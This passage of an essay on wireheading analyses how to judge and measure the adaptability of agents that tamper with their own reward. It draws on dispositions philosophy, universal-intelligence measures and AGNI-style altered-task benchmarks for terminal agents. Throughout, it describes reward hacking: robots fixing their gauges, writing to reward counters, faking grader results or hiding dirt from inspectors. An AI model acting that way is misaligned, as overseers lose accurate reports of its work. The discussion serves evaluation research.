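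Some boundaries are still better than others for a given purpose. Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation of a model should count as part of the model, though they regard the choice as largely a matter of convention. Their rule is sensible for someone buying a robot that will always run with its gauge stuck, because the buyer needs to know how the whole system will behave. It is less useful for finding out what the wire has done to the robot, because that requires comparing the robot with and without the wire, so the wire is not fixed.

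In the argument about wireheading, it is usually better to treat the wire as separate from the agent. People who say that a wire has made a rat less intelligent mean that the same rat used to be more intelligent. If the wire had created a new agent, no agent would have lost any intelligence, because the old agent would no longer exist and the new one would never have had the power to adapt to change.

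A program that has rewritten its own reward is a harder case, because it has no wire to cut. Tugby's condition about removal helps. If the program has added an instruction that overwrites its score, we can delete the instruction and add nothing. If it has erased the code that calculated the score, someone will have to write that code again. This might only give an intact learner something to learn from, which would be closer to feeding a rat than to rebuilding one. Replacing the part of the program that learns would be rebuilding.

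Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, suggests another way to avoid some of the disagreement: state the circumstances. In an example he adapts from another philosopher, a factory worker packs vases in foam and a vandal later tries to smash them. The worker thinks the vases are disposed to break when struck, and the vandal thinks they aren't. Both are right, because the worker means without the foam and the vandal means with it. Similarly, a rat may be able to adapt when the stimulator is off but not when it is on.

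A verdict that specifies the circumstances is more accurate than a simple yes or no, but people who call an agent intelligent seldom specify them, so we need a default. We don't usually judge someone's intelligence by how they act when drunk. This suggests judging a wireheaded agent with the wire removed, at least if that is possible.

### Permanent wires, disuse and wires that others install

Handfield and Bird discuss a proposal by Michael Fara that makes the answer depend on how long the interference lasts. Suppose lemons give someone a stomach-ache unless they drink milk first. Fara thinks that the milk only masks the disposition, but that an operation with the same effect would remove it for good. On this view, a rat loses its power to adapt if it wears a stimulator for life, but not if it wears one for an afternoon.

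Duration alone is a doubtful test. Tugby reports an objection from Sungho Choi about a brick that keeps changing between a rectangle and a sphere. Its rectangular shape is temporary, but while it is rectangular, we still wouldn't say it is disposed to roll. It would also be strange if what a rat can do today depended on whether a vet plans to remove its wire next year.

Whether the wire is permanent matters for predicting what the rat will do. If nobody can ever remove it, the clearest description is that the rat could adapt without the wire but will always have it. A shorter and still reasonable answer is that the rat has lost the power to adapt, since it will never have the chance to use it.

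A wire that stays in for a long time could also do damage. Handfield and Bird note that when firefighters spray a burning building, the water may both stop the fire from spreading and soak the building so that it would no longer burn. A wire might similarly mask an agent's power to adapt at first and slowly destroy it through disuse. Some philosophers think skills in particular need practice to maintain. If so, a rat's recovery after a day on the pedal is poor evidence about whether a rat would recover after a year.

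Unlike an animal, a model with frozen parameters doesn't lose its skills, however long it stands idle. But if it keeps training on a false reward, its parameters keep changing, and it could lose abilities.

A wire that someone else installed is no evidence of how intelligent the agent was beforehand. Olds's rats didn't choose their electrodes, and a clever rat was as likely to get one as a stupid rat. The *Abilities* article quotes Randolph Clarke's argument that if something would stop us from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to us, then it isn't up to us whether we use our capacity. Clarke offers this as an objection to equating abilities with dispositions, but it also gives us a reason not to blame a wired rat for failing. He allows that an agent in this position may still have the general capacity.

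### Four robots and a moved charger

A small example shows how much the verdict can vary. Four robots each run for up to 100 steps. In each step a robot either charges or doesn't, and it stops for good after 20 steps in a row without charging. A working gauge reads "full" only while the robot is charging. After step 50, somebody moves the charger.

Robot A keeps going to the old place. Robot B looks around and resumes charging after missing five steps. Robot C has fixed its gauge at "full" and never moves. Robot D has also fixed its gauge, but it charges exactly as B does because otherwise it would stop running, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protects itself.

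| Robot | Steps charged | Steps running | Steps with the gauge at "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 95 | 100 | 100 |

If we judge the agents by charging or by survival, B and D tie for first place and C comes last. If we judge them by the reward signal, D beats B. Suppose the owner keeps C running by changing its battery whenever it is nearly empty. C's gauge then reads "full" for all 100 steps, so C rises from last place to a tie with D, although it does nothing differently.

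Judging the robots by their own goals is harder. If C wants a full reading, it gets one for 20 steps, or for 100 with the owner's help. But Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets 20° as having the goal of setting 20°, so C's stillness is weak evidence that it wants anything.

None of the table's columns measures the power to adapt. Suppose we test C for it by cutting its wire after step 10, and C behaves like B from then on. If it needs five steps to reach the charger, it charges from step 16 to step 50. It misses five more steps when the charger moves, then charges from step 56 to step 100, for a total of 35 + 45 = 80 steps. If the wire was outside C, then C had the power to adapt all along. In that case B, C and D rank equally for that power and A comes last, even though A beats C in every column.

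A's failure is also better evidence of inability than C's, because A had a working gauge, a dwindling battery and 20 steps to search. But if the wire was part of C, the robot that charged for 80 steps was C's successor, and the original C is still at the bottom.

The timing of the cut also matters. If we cut the wire after step 17, C is as good at searching as it was at step 10, but it has only three steps left and stops before it can reach the charger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call this a difference between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she isn't in a position to do it.

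### A decision procedure

For a real agent, one could proceed as follows:

1. Say what the agent is and whether the wire is part of it. If the question is what the wire has done to the agent, leave the wire outside.
2. Choose a standard of success and use it throughout.
3. With the wire on, change something that matters by that standard. If the agent copes by responding to the change, as D does, it has the power to adapt.
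4. If it fails, check whether it could detect the change and had a reason to respond. Supply whatever was missing and try again. If it now copes, it has the power.
5. If it still fails, disconnect the wire without adding anything else, and allow enough time for a recovery. If the agent recovers, the wire was masking its power.
6. If it doesn't recover, or recovers only after somebody rebuilds it, it probably lacks the power now. To show that the wire destroyed the power, we also need evidence that the agent had it before.

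If nobody can disconnect the wire and step 4 gives no clear result, we can describe how the wired agent behaves, but we can't tell whether its power to adapt is masked or gone.

The most common mistake is to stop after a failure at step 3, which would put C below A. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from even an ordinary model's failure on one test item, because ambiguous wording or an accident in producing the answer could explain it. A tester should repeat steps 3 to 5 with several different changes before deciding that the agent lacks the power to adapt.

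A single success can be just as misleading. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a language model to answer 57 to everything and then asking it for 23 + 34. It gives the right answer without adding the numbers. Robot A would look equally capable if somebody happened to put the charger on its usual route.

People can also change what they count as part of the agent without noticing. They may count the wire as part of the rat when the rat ignores its water, but not when the rat recovers after the wire is cut. They could then conclude both that the rat was unintelligent and that cutting the wire revealed its intelligence, even though no single definition of the rat supports both conclusions.

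## Measuring an agent that may be wireheaded

A yes-or-no answer is often not enough. The owner of two wired robots may want to know which has kept more of its power to adapt, and someone studying a rat may want to know how much it has lost since the operation. Both need a score that the wire doesn't distort.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that gives any agent a score:

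Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It doesn't matter what goes on inside.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
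- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

The weights reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as ordinary intelligence tests do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers but continues with 58, an answer no tester would accept.

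They use reward because a tester can't explain a task to a cat, or to most programs. An animal trainer gives food for the right behaviour and lets the animal work out what is wanted, and the reward in the formula serves the same purpose. They acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't solve the task or that it never found out what the task was.

Suppose there are three environments, with invented complexities far smaller than real ones. In the first, the agent gets reward for choosing a different action each time. In the second, a dirty flat, the agent gets points for cleaning but can also write to the counter that holds them. The third is complicated to watch but gives full reward whatever the agent does, as in one of Legg and Hutter's examples. Three robots try all three environments. The honest robot always works for its points. The seizing robot is just as able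 but writes to the counter when it can. The robot wired from within has its internal signal stuck at the maximum and ignores the tester's reward.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Honest robot | Seizing robot | Robot wired from within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat with an exposed counter | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for anything | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
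| Score | | | 0.3875 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |

The formula treats the counter as part of the flat, so when the seizing robot writes to it, that is just another action followed by high reward. The formula doesn't distinguish this from cleaning. This fits Armstrong's point that we call something wireheading only by comparing it with somebody's purpose, since the formula contains no purpose except reward.

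Still, seizing the counter adds only 0.05 here, because it helps in only one environment. A robot that could only look for counters would score 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.1875, less than half the honest robot's score. A high score over a very wide range of environments is therefore good evidence of ability, even if the agent cheats wherever it can. Cheating is a bigger problem in a practical test, which samples a few environments. If most of them have an exposed counter, the test will mainly measure skill at finding counters.

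A practical test has to sample environments, because no program can compute *K* for all of them. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, and they suggest a test could replace *K* with a complexity measure that also accounts for running time.

The robot wired from within is harder to measure. It may be as able as the other two, but it scores only what the third environment gives every agent. Legg and Hutter consider a similar case, remarking that if an agent had no desire to exercise its intelligence, that intelligence would be "unobservable" and "of no practical consequence". The second point is reasonable for someone who wants to use the agent, but the first is too strong, because a tester can sometimes offer the agent something it does want. Olds's rats would have seemed unintelligent in a maze with an ordinary prize they didn't want, but they learned the maze quickly when the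 reward was electrical stimulation of the brain.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends the measure to environments that can punish as well as reward. If the programming language used to measure *K* is suitably symmetric, each environment has an equally complex mirror image in which every reward becomes a punishment of the same size. An agent that ignores reward does the same thing in both, so its gains and losses cancel and it scores 0. An agent that acts at random also ignores reward and scores 0, so the measure can't distinguish it from a brilliant wireheaded agent.

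On this version, an agent that reliably collects punishments has a negative score. The paper also considers taking the absolute value, which would make such an agent count as intelligent. This is attractive for measuring capacity, because a rat that swims to the wrong card every time must have learned which card is right. An indifferent wirehead would still score 0, though.

### A score the agent never receives

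In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring, who had earlier devised the delusion box, proposed a measure whose score the agent doesn't receive and so can't seize. As in that earlier work, the environment contains the agent's code and can overwrite it, but now it also holds the agent's memory and does the agent's computing.

The tester chooses a utility function, which assigns a number to each history of events. The agent's program need not contain this function or anything like it. The score of a starting program is roughly its expected total utility, which is the sum of the utility at every step, averaged over all possible futures and weighted by their probability. Later steps may count less.

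The example is set in a world like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square block of cells, and some pattern inside it is its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose the test lasts 100 steps, all steps count equally, and a glider arrives after step 10 in half of the possible futures. A program that sits still keeps its heart for 100 steps if nothing comes and for 10 if a glider does, so its score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. A program that dodges four gliders out of five scores

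0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10) = 50 + 41 = 91

Filling an internal counter with points changes neither result. A contented wirehead that never moves gets as much as 55 only because no gliders come in half of the futures. If none ever came, it would tie with the dodger at 100. The tester therefore has to include enough trouble to make sitting still a bad policy.

Orseau and Ring score the program an agent starts with, and the score takes into account everything that later happens to the agent. If the utility is the cleanliness of a floor, a program that will wirehead itself on its second day already has a poor score on its first. To measure the effect of wireheading, one would have to score the agent twice, starting once from its state just before wireheading and once from its state just after.

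An embedded agent can also do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. An environment that contains the agent's code can respond to that code. For any agent that learns from reward, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives this agent 0 and every other agent 1. So no such agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. An experimenter who wires one rat and leaves its littermates alone has built a mild version of that environment, so the rat's low score is partly due to bad luck rather than lack of ability.

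### Scoring what almost every goal requires

The tester still has to choose the utility function, and an agent may not share it. Judging Bostrom's sand-counting machine by the state of the floor would measure its interest in floors, not its intelligence. A 2025 proposal tries to avoid this problem by not using any fixed goal as a yardstick. A machine devoted to making paperclips isn't stupid because it makes few staples, but it needs energy just as a staple-making machine does. The proposal counts an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve subgoals, such as securing energy, that would help with nearly any final goal. Success is averaged across many environments, so one piece of bad luck doesn't lower an able agent's score much.

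This works quite well for a wirehead that guards its supply. Robot D, which rigged its own gauge but kept looking for its charger, would get credit for finding electricity even though it no longer has any of the goals its makers intended.

The measure works less well for a wirehead that is easily satisfied. A robot that needs only one socket and a locked door has no reason to collect more, so it would score below an ambitious robot of equal ability. A very impatient agent would also score low, because it won't spend time building up resources, as would an agent whose goal is to die as soon as possible. The measure hardly applies to a single question with a single answer, where there is nothing to accumulate. The idea is probably more useful for choosing test tasks, such as finding a charger that has been moved, than for defining intelligence.

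The scores that these measures give to two wired robots differ mostly for the robot that defends itself:

| Measure | Robot that sits still on its wire | Robot that guards its wire |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Low | Low, unless earning the tester's reward also protects the wire |
| Embedded agent, utility = survival | Low if there are threats | High |
| Embedded agent, utility = clean floor | Low | Low |
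| Widely useful subgoals | Low | Moderate or high |

All of these measures give the still robot a low score, and none shows whether it would look for its charger if its wire were cut, because they score only what an agent does. To learn more, a tester has to change one thing at a time and compare the results.

### Breaking an assumption on purpose

It is easy to move a water bottle, but harder to find an equivalent change for a program that can do a job in many ways. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated the search for such changes. They studied terminal agents, language models that work by typing commands into a computer. Their system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts from a job an agent can already do and makes one of the agent's assumptions false.

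One job was to start a server in the background and then train a small statistical model. Successful runs started the server with the standard command `nohup`, although the instructions included no guarantee that it would work. AGNI added a script that blocked this way of launching the server. An agent could still start the server directly, so the job remained possible. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, worked out that `nohup` was the obstacle and did without it. In another run, the same model kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got a server running.

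AGNI builds each pair of tasks as follows:

1. A strong model, GPT-5.5, attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. A second call to the model reads the attempts and lists the unstated assumptions behind them.
3. The model designs a change that breaks one assumption, builds the altered environment and writes a new solution. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
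4. AGNI runs both solutions in the altered environment. The new one must succeed and the original one must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no warning about the change, and must succeed at least once.
6. The model reads these attempts turn by turn. Every successful one must show a response to the change.

AGNI also rejects the altered task if any attempt, even a failed one, contains reward hacking. Reward hacking here includes tampering with whatever the grading program inspects, or faking a required step. This is a sensible precaution for testing wireheads, but it covers only the attempts that GPT-5.5 made while AGNI was building the task. A different agent might later find a way to cheat that GPT-5.5 missed.

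Singh and colleagues also checked whether changes designed around GPT-5.5's usual behavior would affect other models. In at least 90% of runs on the altered tasks, the agent encountered the changed component, and at most 2.7% of runs succeeded by bypassing it.

### The gap and what it leaves out

Let *P*(base) be an agent's success rate on the original tasks, *P*(novel) its rate on the altered ones, and *P*(disclosed) its rate when the instructions describe the change without saying what to do about it. Singh and colleagues define

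adaptation gap = *P*(base) − *P*(novel)

disclosure gain = *P*(disclosed) − *P*(novel)

recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

If an agent succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones, and 80% of the altered ones when told about the change, its gap is 30 points and its gain from disclosure is 20 points, so it recovers two-thirds of what it lost.

They tested seven models. On the largest set, 140 pairs of fairly simple tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% on the original tasks to 74.5% on their counterparts, and the average for all seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict scores on the counterparts. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 fell only from 92.7% to 74.7%. This is good evidence for the claim, made in different ways by Wang and Chollet, that skill and adaptability are separate. It is weaker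 evidence about the limits of AI, since these models were no longer the strongest by the end of 2026.

Telling the agents about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, but failing to notice it was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of their runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models often saw the evidence and then repeated what had just failed.

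Among wireheads, disclosure would probably help the robot watching a film of a clean floor, but it would not help the robot that writes its own points, because that robot can already see the dirt.

The gap can be badly misleading for such a robot. An agent that does nothing succeeds on 0% of both the original and the altered tasks, so its gap is zero, which looks better than GPT-5.5's. Singh and colleagues recognise the general problem and advise reading the gap alongside the two success rates. AGNI discards tasks that its solver never completes, because a score that starts at zero can't fall.

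Their training experiments show that this matters for active agents too. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary terminal tasks using two methods, GRPO and ECHO. The last column below is the success rate on altered tasks divided by the rate on the originals.

| Agent | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
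| Qwen3-8B before training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B after ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| An agent that does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

After ECHO, the model coped with nearly four times as many altered tasks as before, yet its gap widened by 13 points. The share of success kept is a more sensible measure of adaptability than the gap, which alone would suggest that the model had become less adaptable. By the share, the model improved after ECHO, whereas GRPO made it more skilled without making it proportionally better at coping with change. But the share is undefined for an idle agent, just as gain per room was for a robot that never cleaned. An idle agent scores zero both before and after the tasks are altered, and no calculation from those two scores can show what it could do.

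A further experiment varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before acting. On the altered tasks, it succeeded 41.5% of the time at the low setting and 61.9% at the high one. A tester who saw only the first figure would have underestimated the model's capacity by at least 20 percentage points. More reasoning isn't always better, though, since Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse on high than on medium.

### Games without instructions

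AGNI changes a familiar task, whereas the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, use puzzles that are new to the agent from the start. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the third version, ARC-AGI-3, as a challenge to "adapt on the fly" to new interactive environments. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but nobody tells it the rules or the aim. Its score depends on how many actions it needs for each level compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

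When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%.

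Smaller systems have also improved quickly in the annual contest, where entries run on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the winning scores announced on December 4 were 91.25% on the older ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year before, and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. As it plays, it tests guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time and records in files which guesses held up. It does not train on the test games. So an agent can adapt to a new game by keeping notes, without changing its parameters.

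These scores are strong evidence that current AI agents can adapt to unfamiliar problems of this kind. Anyone testing a wirehead can learn more by comparing the scores that a single model got under different conditions. GPT-6 Astra's two results came from different harnesses, meaning the software that passes observations to a model and stores its work. The standard harness kept only the notes the model chose to carry forward, while the other also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6, after its developers let the model retain its reasoning and compress long histories.

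Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. They used a higher effort setting to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better result. This probably raised the second score somewhat, but it can't account for most of the difference.

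None of these models was wireheaded, and missing memory is a different problem. But a tester who had seen only the 13% result might have concluded that the model lacked the capacity, just as someone watching a rat press its pedal might conclude that it can't find water. It seems fair to credit some of the ability to the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, since they worked out a good way to play, but less fair to credit a setting that only stops the software from discarding the model's reasoning.

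### A protocol

Suppose an owner wants to know what wireheading has done to a cleaning robot that writes points into its own memory. The owner could set up 50 pairs of flats. Each pair has an ordinary flat and one in which something the robot relies on has changed, such as a door that now opens the other way. The robot would then clean them under several conditions, with results like these invented ones:

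| Condition | Ordinary flats | Changed flats |
|---|---|---|
| Wire on, nothing offered | 4% | 2% |
| Wire on, and the memory cell opens only after the floor is clean | 78% | 56% |
| The same, and the tester describes the change | – | 70% |
| A copy of the robot with the wire removed | 80% | 60% |
| A robot of the same model that never had a wire | 82% | 64% |

In the first row the gap is only two points, the smallest in the table, because the robot hardly cleans. When the robot has to clean to reach its points, the gap is 22 points, and describing the change recovers 14 of them. The copy without the wire does about as well as the robot that never had one. On changed flats they differ by two out of 50, which could easily be chance. So the wire has stopped this robot from using its power to adapt but has done little, if any, damage to the power itself.

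Getting figures like these takes four precautions, and each can go wrong.

The tester should judge the floor with an instrument that the robot can't alter, and should keep the result separate from the robot's reward signal. If they are the same number, the robot can fake its result. Protecting that number from the robot would also prevent wireheading, so the tester could no longer see how the robot behaves when wireheaded.

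This precaution fails if the robot can influence what the instrument measures. A robot that can't touch the inspector's camera might still push the dirt under a rug. A second check that works differently, such as weighing the dust in the bin, is worth having, although a robot that tips out its bin and refills it would defeat that too. AGNI's practice of reading through each run, not just its result, is slower but catches more.

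A tester should offer the agent what it pursues. For the robot this means access to its memory cell, and for a rat it might mean electric current. Otherwise, the tester measures the agent's interest in the task as much as its ability.

Offering a reward may not work if the wire already supplies as much reward as the agent can get, or if the tester has guessed wrongly what the agent wants. Even if the reward is good, an agent may fail because it misunderstood the task. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so a test that uses coloured lights might make a capable rat look slow. A tester can check for these problems by first offering the same reward for a very easy task. If the agent fails that too, its failure on a harder task is little evidence about its power to adapt.

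A success can also mislead, because the agent may be able to learn only what leads to its wire. The tester should therefore vary the tasks as widely as possible and include some in which the reward comes only after a long chain of unrelated steps.

Where possible, an experimenter should test the agent with the wire cut. With a rat, this means switching off the stimulator, but the rat may change between the first test and the second through age, practice or illness. With a program, the experimenter can avoid this problem by copying it, removing the wire from the copy and keeping the original for comparison.

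The cut may remove too much or too little. If someone has to rewrite code that the robot erased, they may also improve the part that learns. When Singh and colleagues included altered tasks in Qwen3-8B's GRPO training, its success on new altered tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, so a wirehead that recovered after similar training might have gained an ability it never had. On the other hand, a robot that still knows how to reach its memory cell may wire itself again halfway through the test. Recovery may also take time, so the tester should measure the agent repeatedly to see whether it is improving.

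An agent that does nothing can also score well when a task changes. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so an intelligent player will say yes by the thirteenth. But on that note, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dull to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Similarly, a wired robot that stays in its corner will survive a change that happens to punish movement. A few such accidents don't matter if the tester uses many different changes and checks that an agent with no wire can usually cope with them.

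**An evaluation should report capacity and exercise separately.** Exercise is what the robot does with its wire on and no special incentive. In the example, it succeeds in 2% of changed flats under those conditions, but its capacity, meaning what it can do under the best fair conditions, is at least 60%. The evaluation should also report success in ordinary flats, so that nobody mistakes an idle robot's small gap between ordinary and changed flats for resilience.

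The figure for capacity is always a minimum, because a better offer or a better harness might raise it, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore depends partly on how hard the tester tried. If testers put more effort into the unwired robot than into the wired one, that effort will itself create a difference between the two figures. The disclosed result, 70% here, also needs its own line, because a robot that has been told about the change no longer has to discover it, which is part of adapting.
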